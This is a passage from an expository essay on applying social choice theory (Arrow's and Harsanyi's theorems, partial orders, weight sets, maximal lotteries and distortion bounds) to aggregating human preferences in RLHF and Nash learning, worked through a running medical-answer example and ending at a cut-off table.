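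The degrees record how close people are to agreement, but a developer who wants to act on them needs a cut-off. Ranking one answer above another whenever more than half of the people prefer it brings back the majority cycle. A higher cut-off prevents cycles if there are few enough answers. Nobody with a consistent ranking can agree with every step of a cycle, so the average support for the steps of a four-answer cycle is at most 3/4. A cut-off above 3/4 therefore rules out cycles among four answers, though in the medical example it again excludes only D. With 100 answers, the cut-off would have to exceed 99%. An assistant can write practically unlimited answers, so only unanimity rules out every possible cycle.

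A high cut-off also gives up transitivity. Suppose the cut-off is 85%, and 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, but only 80% prefer A to C. The rule then ranks A above B and B above C but leaves A and C unranked. Because the result is no longer a partial order, Weymark's theorem does not apply, and the rule can give nobody a veto.

### When the ranking must have a top

In *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues also allow individuals to leave pairs of options unranked. They define a dictator as someone whose strict preferences the rule always adopts. The rule never contradicts a weak dictator's strict preferences, but it may leave those pairs unranked. The unanimity order has no dictator, but it makes everyone a weak dictator. The term is too harsh here, because everyone has the same veto and so nobody has an advantage.

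A developer might accept unranked pairs lower down but want all the best options to be tied, so that the assistant could give any of them. Pini and colleagues prove that if the social ranking must have a single top level or a single bottom level for every profile, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence has a weak dictator. The unanimity order does not always meet this requirement. The ranking in the medical example has a single bottom level, because D is below everything else, but if two groups had exactly opposite rankings, the unanimity order would leave every pair unranked.

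If the individual rankings are complete, Weymark's theorem implies that a rule that must always produce a single top or bottom level has a dictator in Arrow's sense. The theorem gives such a rule an oligarchy, and the oligarchy can have only one member. If it had two, and they ranked all the options in opposite orders, the rule would leave every pair unranked, so there would be no single top or bottom level. The unanimity order avoids dictatorship only because it is allowed to leave open which option is best.

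Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, object that a group cannot leave options unranked indefinitely. Somebody must eventually choose, and that choice fills any gap at the top of the ranking. The choices that would be made from every possible set of options fill the remaining gaps. They therefore require a complete social ranking even when individuals leave some pairs unranked.

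On this view, gaps in people's rankings make Arrow's problem worse, because even a dictatorship can violate independence. Suppose the dictator has no view on A, B and C, and the rule ranks them in that order. The dictator then decides that C is better than A but still has no view on the other pairs, and nobody else changes their mind. Independence requires the rule to keep A above B and B above C, so transitivity puts A above C, contrary to the dictator's preference.

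If a developer fills the gaps with a default, the result can be a cycle. Suppose answer C is more cautious than B, and B is more cautious than A. Whenever groups disagree about two answers, the assistant's rule ranks the more cautious one higher. One group ranks the answers A, C, B and the other ranks them B, A, C. They disagree about A and B, so the rule ranks B above A. They also disagree about B and C, so it ranks C above B. But both groups prefer A to C, so A ranks above C, C above B, and B above A. The rule respects unanimity and independence and has no dictator, so Arrow's theorem implies that it must fail to produce a transitive ranking for some combination of group preferences.

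The assistant could still answer by picking the most cautious undominated option. With A, B and C available, it would pick B, because both groups prefer A to C, which rules out C. If only B and C were available, it would pick C. These choices respect unanimity on each menu, but no single ranking is consistent with both. Puppe and Tasnádi are right that acting resolves the gaps in the ranking, but an assistant can resolve them without following a ranking, for example by using a lottery.

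### How many gaps a cycle requires

Conflicts between moral principles can produce cycles even when there is only one person to satisfy. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, studied such cycles in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One example, due to Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a small population of very happy people and changes it in three steps:

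1. Make everyone slightly happier and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. This does not seem to make things worse, since it benefits the existing people and the new lives are worth living.
2. Remove the inequality by giving everyone the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the people just added. If enough people were added, this seems at least as good.
3. Raise everyone's welfare a little, but keep it very low. This is better, because the population is the same size and everyone gains.

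The final population should therefore be better than the first. But many people think some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living. The four judgments form a cycle, so no complete ranking can be consistent with all of them.

A partial order can avoid contradicting any of these judgments by leaving some of the comparisons unranked. Eckersley proved that it must leave at least two unranked, however long the cycle is. If only one comparison were unranked, the others would form a chain linking its two outcomes, so transitivity would rank those outcomes.

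The same reasoning applies to the majority cycle in the medical example. A developer who keeps the majorities for A over B and B over C must also rank A above C, although two thirds of people prefer C to A. To avoid contradicting any majority, the developer has to leave at least two of the three pairs unranked. The unanimity order of groups 1 and 2 does this by ranking B above C and leaving A unranked against both. Eckersley's theorem does not determine which comparison to keep. The three majorities are equally large, so a rule that treats all groups alike and all answers alike has to leave all three pairs unranked.

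Eckersley also considered probability distributions over complete rankings. For a cycle of n requirements, any such distribution violates at least one requirement with probability 1/n or more. Every complete ranking violates at least one requirement, so the n probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/n. In the medical example, giving each group's ranking a probability of one third meets this bound exactly, because each majority preference then fails with probability one third.

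Eckersley's method starts with principles that require a particular ranking of each pair in a cycle. Arrow's independence condition requires only that the rule rank a pair the same way when people's other preferences change, whatever that ranking is. The method therefore does not turn Arrow's theorem into a statement about uncertainty. Weymark's theorem is the closer counterpart, because it keeps Arrow's conditions and shows where the rule must leave options unranked.

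Eckersley recommended uncertain objectives for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions. He listed several ways a system could act under such objectives, including asking for human supervision and searching for a clearly better action, but acknowledged that none was ideal.

### Does the theorem rule out universal alignment?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. In his model, the people who supply feedback rank an AI system's outputs, and a voting rule combines their rankings. He concluded that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through a democratic process, and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Arrow's theorem only partly supports the first conclusion, and the second rests mainly on a different theorem, Sen's result about individual rights.

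Voting rules can give different results, as the earlier example with 23 voters showed, but Arrow's theorem does not rule out every democratic rule. Mishra describes democratic norms as treating everyone who gives feedback equally, and the Borda count does that. It also respects unanimous preferences and always produces a complete ranking. Standard RLHF follows the Borda count when the reward model can score each answer freely, so it already avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up independence. The drawback is that its ranking of two answers can depend on what people think of a third.

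Whether that drawback is serious depends on the case for independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers have said surprisingly little to justify the condition. Arrow argued that a social choice should rest on observable preferences, and that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. Gerry Mackie replied that independence also excludes preferences about available options. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

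A third option can also provide useful information. In the medical example, group 2 ranks C between B and A, while groups 1 and 3 put nothing between A and B. This suggests that group 2 cares more about the choice between A and B, and the utilities confirm it, with a gap of 9 points for group 2 and 3 points for each of the others. The Borda count uses this clue, which violates independence. But the clue is unreliable, because near-copies of an answer can distort Borda scores. Independence would protect the comparison of A and B from this distortion, so it is more attractive for AI systems, whose developers control the set of options, than for an election with a fixed list of candidates.

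Another reply to Mishra is that Arrow's theorem assumes ordinal data. Arrow excluded strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Eckersley similarly suggests that the theorem may not apply to AI systems because it relies on people's preferences being impossible to compare. (He also mentions the need to give people a reason to be honest, but that is not one of Arrow's conditions.) If a point of utility means the same for everyone, adding up the utilities gives a complete ranking that respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the ranking of any two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.

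This reply is weaker in practice than in theory. A developer who collects only pairwise choices, as most do for RLHF, is close to the situation Arrow described. Collecting ratings would provide more information, but the developer would still have to decide how to compare one person's ratings with another's.

The theorem also requires a rule to work for every possible combination of individual preferences, so it does not show how often a given rule will fail. The Stanford entry cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues that found deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the single-peaked pattern that avoids majority cycles. A developer can check the group's actual preferences for cycles before deciding how much the theorem matters.

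Mishra's practical recommendations do not depend on universal alignment being impossible. He proposes that developers publish the voting rule they use, for example in the model's documentation. Different rules can choose different outputs from the same rankings, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model's behaviour reflects its annotators' preferences or the developer's choice of rule without knowing the rule. He also recommends building models for particular groups of users. This removes the need for a social ranking across those groups when one group's answers do not affect another, though members of the same group may still disagree.

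## Does measuring strength of preference settle the matter?

Arrow let an aggregation rule use only the order in which people rank the options, which can leave out what matters most. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) repeats Pearce's 2021 example of five children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, and the fifth dies of an illness that the other plan would cure. Four of the five prefer the plan with more toys, but anyone who knew how much each child stood to gain or lose would choose the other.

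The table of utilities in the medical example shows how strong each group's preferences are. To use it to choose between A, B and C, someone also has to decide how a point for one group compares with a point for another.

### Why the groups need a common scale

Group 1 gives A, B and D utilities of 10, 7 and 0. If these come from choices between gambles, its members would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of D. Doubling all three numbers or adding a constant would not change those choices. The utilities therefore measure how B compares with A and D for group 1, but not how much B matters to group 1 compared with group 2.

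Utilities of this kind do not escape Arrow's theorem by themselves, as Sen (1999) recalled in his Nobel lecture. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why. Preferences over gambles reveal the ratios between gaps in utility. For example, group 1's gap between A and B is three sevenths of its gap between B and D. Each ratio involves at least three options, but under independence, a rule's ranking of two options cannot depend on utilities for a third. For A and B alone, group 2's utilities of 1 and 10 carry the same information as 1 and 1.1, because a change of scale turns one pair into the other. The rule can therefore use only each group's order of the two options, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

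When a developer adds the utilities, the choice of scale can decide the winner, as it did when doubling group 3's utilities put C ahead of B. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) gives another example, with two populations of equal size. In the first, 90% prefer option a to option b, and in the second, 70% prefer b. Option a has the higher average utility if everyone cares equally, but b has the higher average if everyone in the second population cares three times as much as people in the first.

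Fitting a separate reward model to each group's comparisons gives each group's rewards a unit, but the unit is misleading because differences between Bradley–Terry rewards measure how consistently a group chooses. If a group's members answered carelessly, these differences would be smaller, and the group's preferences would count for less when the groups' rewards are added together.

The rules a developer can use also depend on which comparisons between groups are possible. Roberts reports that if only gaps in utility are comparable, the rules that meet Arrow's conditions are weighted sums, and treating all groups alike makes the weights equal. If only levels are comparable, so that we know who is worse off but not by how much, equal treatment and a mild concern for the worse-off lead to choosing the option under which the worst-off group fares best. In the medical example, B wins if the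 groups' gaps are comparable, and C wins if only their levels are.

Some rules seem to avoid comparing strength of preference across groups. One scales each group's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, then adds them. In the medical example, C wins with 1.9, ahead of B with 1.825 and A with 1.6. But if the developer removes D, which every group ranks last, the scales change and B beats C by 1.57 to 1.56.

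Peitler and Schlag describe two ways a developer can fix the scales under this rule. The first uses only the options on the menu, as above, so removing one option may change how the others rank. The second uses every conceivable option, which violates independence because opinions about unavailable options then affect the result. The second is awkward for an assistant, which can write almost anything. A single appalling answer that it would never give could stretch a group's scale and so reduce that group's influence over all the ordinary answers.

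The developer could instead multiply the utilities. The products are 50 for A, 140 for B and 162 for C, so C wins. Doubling group 3's utilities doubles all three products, so C still wins, but adding 5 to each of group 3's utilities makes B win, by 490 to 252. The developer therefore no longer needs to know how the groups' units compare, but does need to know where each group's zero lies. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that rules like this meet all of Arrow's conditions, including independence, if every utility is positive and has a meaningful zero. Baccelli argues that they still compare people, but with different information.

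### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It makes three assumptions:

- Each group's preferences over lotteries follow the expected value of a utility function.
- Society's preferences over lotteries do too.
- If every group finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society (the Pareto condition).

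Harsanyi's theorem says that society's utility function u₀ must then have the form

u₀ = θ₁ × u₁ + θ₂ × u₂ + θ₃ × u₃ + a constant,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the groups' utility functions and none of the weights θ is negative.

If two lotteries give each group the same expected utility, every group is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too. Society's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the list of the groups' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries averages their lists. It also averages society's values for them, because society follows expected utility. A function that always preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. The Pareto condition ensures that no weight has to be negative.

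The theorem does not contradict Arrow's, because it applies to one profile at a time and has no independence condition linking different profiles. It also does not determine the weights. In the medical example, different weights can put A, B and C in any of the six orders. For instance, equal weights on groups 1 and 3 and none on group 2 give the order A, C, B. Only D's position at the bottom is fixed, and that already followed from the unanimity order.

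Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether the sum measures welfare. Members of group 1 may be indifferent between B for certain and a 70% chance of A because B does them 70% as much good as A. Or B may do them only half as much good, and they may be indifferent because they dislike gambling with medical advice. Their utilities are 10, 7 and 0 in both cases. The utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem describe attitudes to risk, so calling the sum total welfare requires a separate argument.

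Harsanyi argued that an impartial judge would choose as if behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which place in society she would occupy. If she thought herself equally likely to belong to any of the three groups, she could choose the answer with the highest expected utility. But she would first have to compare being in group 1 and getting answer A with being in group 3 and getting answer C, and the groups' own choices do not show how those compare.

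In 1967, Peter Diamond challenged a different assumption, that a society's preferences should follow expected utility. A society that follows expected utility never ranks a lottery above the best of its possible outcomes. It therefore cannot favour drawing lots when two people have equal claims to something only one can have, although many people think drawing lots is fairer than giving it to one of them outright.

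### Admitting a range of weights

In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen developed a continuum of assumptions between full comparability of different people's utilities and none. He later illustrated the idea in his Nobel lecture with the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, without knowing exactly how one person's utility converts into another's.

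The method replaces a single weighting with a weight set W, the collection of weightings that a developer regards as admissible. One option ranks at least as high as another when

w₁ × u₁(x) + w₂ × u₂(x) + w₃ × u₃(x) ≥ w₁ × u₁(y) + w₂ × u₂(y) + w₃ × u₃(y) for every (w₁, w₂, w₃) in W.

If the admissible weightings disagree about a pair, it stays unranked.

Suppose the weights add up to 1 and each group's weight is at least 0.3. A point for one group then counts for at most a third more than a point for another. There are infinitely many such weightings, but only the three most extreme need checking. Every other weighting is an average of these three, so if one option scores higher than another under all three, it also scores higher under the rest.

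| Weights of groups 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 0.4 |

B scores higher than A in every row, so B ranks above A. C scores higher than B only in the last row and lower than A only in the first, so C is unranked against both. B and C form the undominated set. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so the unanimity order could not rule out A. The weight set does rule it out, because those groups would lose only 3 points each by getting B instead, while group 2 would gain 9.

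Raising the minimum weight shrinks the weight set, which can add rankings but never reverse one.

| Minimum weight for each group | Rankings among A, B and C | Undominated set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A, B, C |
| 0.2 | None | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | B above A | B, C |
| 0.31 | B and C above A | B, C |
| 0.32 | B above C, C above A | B |
| One third | B above C, C above A | B |

With a minimum weight of 0, one group can receive all the weight, so every group can block a ranking and the result is the unanimity order. A minimum of one third forces the weights to be equal, which produces a single score. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, observes that rough comparisons can rank far more pairs than unanimity does. They are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to move money from the extremely rich to the extremely poor. Choosing between B and C is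 harder because their totals differ by only one point under equal weights, so the developer would need to compare the groups almost exactly.

A weight set also reduces the power of a lone dissenter. Under the unanimity order, one dissenter can leave a pair unranked, which makes that order weak in large populations. Suppose a million people prefer B to D by one point each, and no person's point may count for more than twice another's. One person who preferred D could keep the pair unranked only if she preferred it by at least half a million points.

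Compromises can also do well under this method. If the developer adds answer E, worth 6, 7 and 6 to the three groups, E scores 6.3, 6.4 and 6.3 in the three rows. E therefore ranks above A and D. It also ranks above C, because the two tie in the last row and E scores higher in the others. This leaves only B and E.

### Where do the limits come from?

A minimum weight of 0.3 has no meaning without a reference scale. If the developer doubled group 3's utilities and kept the same limits, C would beat every other answer in all three rows. The limits depend on a judgment that the groups' utilities in the table are already roughly comparable, and that judgment needs support from something other than the groups' choices.

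Sen argued in his Nobel lecture that this evidence need not be about feelings. People who have long gone without something may learn to want less of it, so a small reported gap in utility can hide a large deprivation. He proposed comparing what people are able to do and be. In the medical example, a developer could check whether people in each group can afford a doctor, or how often a misleading answer would harm them. Such evidence will rarely give an exact rate of exchange between groups, but it may rule out some rates.

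The weights can also differ between pairs of options. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, gave people more weight on the pairs they felt more strongly about, relative to some norm. This too produces a sequence of partial orders, each more complete than the one before.

People may disagree about the comparisons themselves. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) examines a theory that bases comparisons on people's preferences about living other people's lives. One person might prefer being Agnes in one situation to being Brandon in another, and someone else might prefer the reverse. Combining such judgments raises a version of Arrow's problem, and accepting only unanimous judgments leaves a vast number of comparisons unsettled.

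A developer who asks the groups to set the limits would face the same difficulty. Suppose each group says its own weight could reasonably be as high as 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others. If the developer allows all three proposals and every weighting between them, the minimum weight falls to 0.2, and A, B and C are all unranked again. Greaves and Lederman think the most promising solution for the theory they examine is to drop independence when combining people's comparisons.

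Groups might instead agree on how their utilities compare but disagree about how much priority the worse-off should get. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) study social rankings for such cases, using a set of functions that all favour reducing inequality but to different degrees. In the medical example, suppose each function converts each group's utility into a social value, with each extra point of utility adding no more than the last, and then adds up the values. If the same conversion applies to every group, all such functions rank A below both B and C but differ on how they order B and C. E ranks above all the other answers, including B, which has the same total utility but a much less even distribution.

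### When a group cannot make up its mind

So far, each group has had a single utility function. If a group is undecided, a multi-utility representation, which uses a set of utility functions, describes its preferences better. Suppose group 3 cannot settle on a value from 2 to 10 for B, the answer with warnings, while its other utilities stay the same. It then has one utility function for each value in that range, and cannot rank B against either A or C.

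Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences. They use a set of utility functions to represent each group's preferences, and another set to represent society's. They prove that the Pareto condition holds exactly when every function in society's set is a constant plus a weighted sum of one function from each group's set, with no negative weights. The proof requires a technical condition on the groups' sets, which a developer can always meet if finitely many functions are enough to describe each group's preferences.

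If each group has a complete ranking of the options but society does not, the theorem gives a set of weightings of the groups' utility functions. This is Sen's weight set, so a developer who accepts Harsanyi's other assumptions but does not require a complete social ranking ends up with partial comparability.

The theorem allows a developer to ignore a group's indecision. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a developer could keep only the function in which group 3 values B at 2. Society would then rank C above B, by 6.3 to 5.9, even though no group thinks C is at least as good as B. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B, and group 3 cannot say which is better. The ranking still meets the Pareto condition, because society's one function is a weighted sum of one function from each group.

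Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, rule this out with a condition they call Pareto*: if no group finds one lottery at least as good as another, society must not either. They assume that there are two outcomes that all the functions of all the groups rank in the same order, as they do here with A above D. They prove that Pareto* holds exactly when, whichever function we pick from each group's set, society's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked.

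Under the Pareto condition, each of society's functions must come from some combination of the groups' functions. Under Pareto*, every such combination must produce at least one of society's functions, so a developer cannot drop combinations that lead to an unwelcome answer. Kurata and Nakamura show that if all groups have the same set of functions, apart from differences of scale, the two conditions together require society to have that set too. Under the Pareto condition alone, if three groups were all unsure whether B was worth 2 or 10, the developer could decide for them.

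Both conditions allow a group to have no influence. A developer who copied group 1's preferences would satisfy both, because any view all the groups share is also group 1's. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) considers stronger requirements that would exclude this. One is that if a single person cannot compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, society should leave the options unranked. The paper shows that under these requirements, society's preferences still take the form of a sum for any finite population, even if some people regard one good as infinitely more important than another.

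### When groups disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. In practice, people often disagree about what an answer will lead to. Suppose one group hopes that a full answer to a medical question will lead readers to visit doctors less often, and another group hopes that it will lead them to visit more often. The full answer is worth 10 to a group if visits change in the direction it wants, and −10 if they change in the other direction. A referral is worth 1 to each group whatever happens.

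Suppose the first group is 80% sure that visits would fall, and the second is 80% sure that they would rise. Both expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 from the full answer, so both prefer it to the referral. But whichever way visits change, one group gains 10 and the other loses 10, so the full answer gives a total of 0, compared with 2 for the referral. The groups agree on the full answer only because each expects to gain, which economists call spurious unanimity.

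Harsanyi's theorem fails when groups disagree about probabilities in this way. Society's value for an answer would have to be a weighted sum of the groups' expected utilities, each calculated with that group's own probabilities. If the groups have equal weights, the first group's utilities count four times as much as the second's if visits fall, because the first group considers a fall four times as likely as the second group does, and the second group's count four times as much if visits rise. Society would therefore value the same outcome differently depending on how visits changed, which no single utility function can represent.

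Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved others in the 1990s. When people hold different beliefs, society cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility with a single set of beliefs, except in special cases such as letting one group decide everything. Danan and colleagues note that even shared beliefs may not be enough if people dislike not knowing the probabilities.

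The problem also affects the unanimity order, because that order treats any ranking the groups agree on as settled. If the groups ranked answers by what they expected each one to lead to, they could agree on some rankings because of predictions that cannot all be right. Pairwise comparisons do not reveal this, since a person who picks the full answer does not say what she thinks will happen next.

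One response is to weaken the Pareto condition. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society should have to respect unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society's utilities can then be a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, and its beliefs a weighted average of their beliefs. To apply this, a developer would have to ask people what they think an answer will lead to and, separately, how good or bad each result would be. In the example, equal weights would give a rise and a fall in visits the same probability. The full answer would then have an expected value of 0 for each group, so the referral would rank higher, even though both groups had asked for the full answer.

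## How can a system act when several options remain acceptable?

Comparing how strongly groups feel can shrink the undominated set, but it often leaves more than one option. In the medical example, the unanimity order leaves A, B and C, and requiring each group's weight to be at least 0.3 still leaves B and C, but the user needs an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* cites evidence that people facing the same problem in their own lives often handle it in two stages. They discard whatever is worse in every respect, then choose among the rest by some other criterion, often partly at random.

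A developer has four main ways to handle the second stage. The assistant can pick an answer by formula, pick one at random, give several answers (or different answers to different users), or leave the decision to someone else.

### Picking by formula

A scalarisation is any formula that turns a vector of utilities into one number, such as a weighted sum, a product or the lowest utility. With equal weights, B has the highest sum, while C has the highest product and the highest minimum utility. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the appeal of the product with two answers. One is worth 2 to everybody, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Their sums are equal, but the first answer, which nobody finds poor, has the higher product.

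The formulas diverge further when a weak compromise is available. Suppose the assistant can also give answer F, worth 5, 5 and 4 to the three groups, and that the earlier compromise E is unavailable, since E (worth 6, 7 and 6) would dominate F. F is undominated because A is worse for group 2, B for group 3 and C for group 1. Its lowest utility is 4, compared with 3 for C, so the worst-off rule now picks F. The product is still highest for C, at 162 compared with 100 for F.

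F never has the highest weighted sum. Choosing among A, B and C with equal probability gives every group a higher expected utility (6.67, 5.67 and 5.33) than F does, so this mixture has a higher weighted sum than F under every weighting. The mixture's sum is the average of the sums for A, B and C, so at least one of those three must also have a higher sum than F.

Conversely, if there are finitely many options and no mixture is better than a given option for every group, some weighted sum ranks that option first or tied for first. E meets this condition. Equal weights tie it with B, and weights of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 put it first, by 6.3 to 6.15. A developer who searches for compromises by trying many weights can therefore find E but never F.

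Missing F matters when the system chooses only once, as when a hospital asks the assistant to write one leaflet for all its patients. F gives each group at least 4, whereas a random choice among the other three leaves some group with 3, 2 or 1. Over thousands of requests, missing F does not matter, because the mixture gives every group a better average than F does.

Even the worst-off rule would no longer select F if the developer applied it to averages over many requests. Answering with A about 25% of the time, B 30% and C 45% gives every group an average of about 5.9, the highest these answers allow for the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF uses expected rewards, so it ranks mixtures like this above F. The developer must therefore choose both a formula and whether to apply it to each answer or to the average.

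Some formulas also need richer data. A rule that favours answers with broad appeal cannot work from one comparison per person, because the results can look the same whether people are indifferent between two answers or evenly split over them.

Any of these formulas reduces each answer to a single score again. This approach still has an advantage over standard RLHF, because the formula is explicit and anyone with the vectors can see which answer a different formula would have selected.

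### Picking at random

Because of the majority cycle, each of A, B and C loses to another answer by two to one. A lottery can avoid this. Let the margin of x over y be the share of people who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p such that, for every other distribution q,

the average margin of x over y is at least zero, when x comes from p and y comes from q.

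In the medical example, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. Against an assistant that always answers A, the lottery ties when it produces A, wins by a margin of one third when it produces C, and loses by the same margin when it produces B, so its average margin is zero. The same is true against an assistant that always answers B or always answers C, and everyone prefers the lottery to D. The game resembles rock, paper, scissors, where a player who favours one move is easy to beat.

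If one option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. When three options beat one another in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) give an example with 100 delegates and four budgets. Budget P beats Q by 40 votes, Q beats R by 10 and R beats P by 10. The lottery assigns a probability of one sixth each to P and Q, two thirds to R and zero to the fourth budget. Money, unlike the answers to a patient's question, can be divided, so the delegates could adopt the mixture itself, which would spend 25% on education, 27% on transport, 30% on health and 18% on the military.

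Brandl and Brandt proved that maximal lotteries follow from a version of Arrow's conditions. They keep the Pareto condition and independence, but they let options include lotteries and do not require preferences to be transitive. They require preferences to be continuous and convex, which roughly means that tiny changes in probability never reverse a preference and that mixing two lotteries that are each better than a third gives a lottery that is also better than the third. Under these and some technical conditions, only one rule treats everybody alike. It ranks one lottery above another when the first has a positive average margin, so the maximal lotteries are ranked highest. Social preferences can still form a cycle among A, B and C, but there is always a best lottery.

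The theorem holds only if people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome, regardless of how much better it is. Group 1 would have to choose a gamble with a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a refusal over a certain answer with warnings, because the gamble turns out better 60% of the time. Yet by the group's own utilities, the gamble has an expected utility of 6 and the answer with warnings has a utility of 7. Brandl and Brandt say that recent experiments support their account of how people compare lotteries. If people maximise expected utility instead, Arrow's impossibility returns, as Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler showed in 1977 for four or more alternatives.

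Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Rémi Munos and colleagues, trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. It replaces the reward model with one that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The language model is then trained against versions of itself to produce the preferred answer, until neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. As in RLHF, a penalty discourages large departures from earlier behaviour. Because no step requires one score per answer, the method still works when majority preferences form a cycle.

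Exact copies of an answer do not disturb a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. Adding a new compromise can also change the lottery in surprising ways. If E joins the original four answers, majorities prefer E to A and C, but prefer B to E. E does at least as well as C against every rival, so the lottery drops C and gives A, B and E a third each. Group 3's expected utility falls from 5.33 to 4.33, even though E is worth more to group 3 than A or B. F would never appear in the lottery, because majorities prefer A, B and C to it.

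### How much average utility can a method lose?

Both RLHF and Nash learning use comparisons, which say little about how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this can cost. They define a method's distortion as

(highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve) / (average utility of the trained assistant),

in the worst case over all populations. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how consistently people choose. At β = 5, a person chooses correctly 73% of the time when the gap in utility is 0.2 and over 99% of the time when it is 1.

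| Method | No limit on changing the assistant's behaviour | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Standard RLHF | Between about β and β²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with β |

These figures hold for large β and unlimited data. The exact bound for Nash learning is (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)). At β = 5 the bound is 2.53, so Nash learning is guaranteed at least 39% of the best possible average.

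No method can guarantee less distortion if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose that 2.5% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. At β = 5, every comparison splits almost exactly in half, because the many people with a faint preference offset the few with a strong one. The answer favored by the few has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with 0.01 for the others, but there is no way to identify it from the data.

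Nash learning reaches this limit because of a simple property: its answers win at least half of their comparisons with those of any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. A win rate is a curved function of utilities, but a straight line bounds it:

σ(β × (u − v)) − ½ ≤ β × (u/4 − ℓ × v), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β.

Let u be the utility of the trained assistant's answer and v the utility of the best policy's answer. The left side averages at least zero, so the assistant's average utility divided by 4 is at least ℓ times the best policy's average utility. So the distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ).

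RLHF does worse because it fits one reward to whichever comparisons are most common. Suppose 97% of people value answers X, Y and Z at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. At β = 5, X beats Y 71% of the time. But if nearly all comparisons involve Z, the fitted rewards depend on how X and Y do against Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X beats Z 3.2% of the time, so Y gets a higher reward than X. This doesn't matter if the assistant can give Z, which has the highest reward. But if the penalty on changing its behaviour keeps Z rare, the assistant learns to give Y, with an average utility of 0.03, instead of X, with 0.19.

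Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting the same kind of score to users' votes. A model at the top could therefore be much less useful on average than one further down.

These bounds are worst cases, and they measure loss in average utility on a shared scale. Someone who rejects adding utilities together, or doubts that the groups' utilities are comparable, has no reason to minimise distortion. The bounds also grow with β, because people who always choose their favourite reveal nothing about how much they prefer it. The groups in the medical example always choose their favourite, so the theorem provides no guarantee for them. The maximal lottery's total in that example is still 17.67, or 93% of B's 19.

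### Lotteries that follow group size

A maximal lottery depends on majorities, so its probabilities can differ widely from the groups' relative sizes. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a method whose probabilities stay closer to those sizes in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. The table shows the probabilities from both methods for the medical example as group 1 grows and the other two groups remain equal to each other in size.

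| Sizes of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Maximal lottery over A, B and C | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
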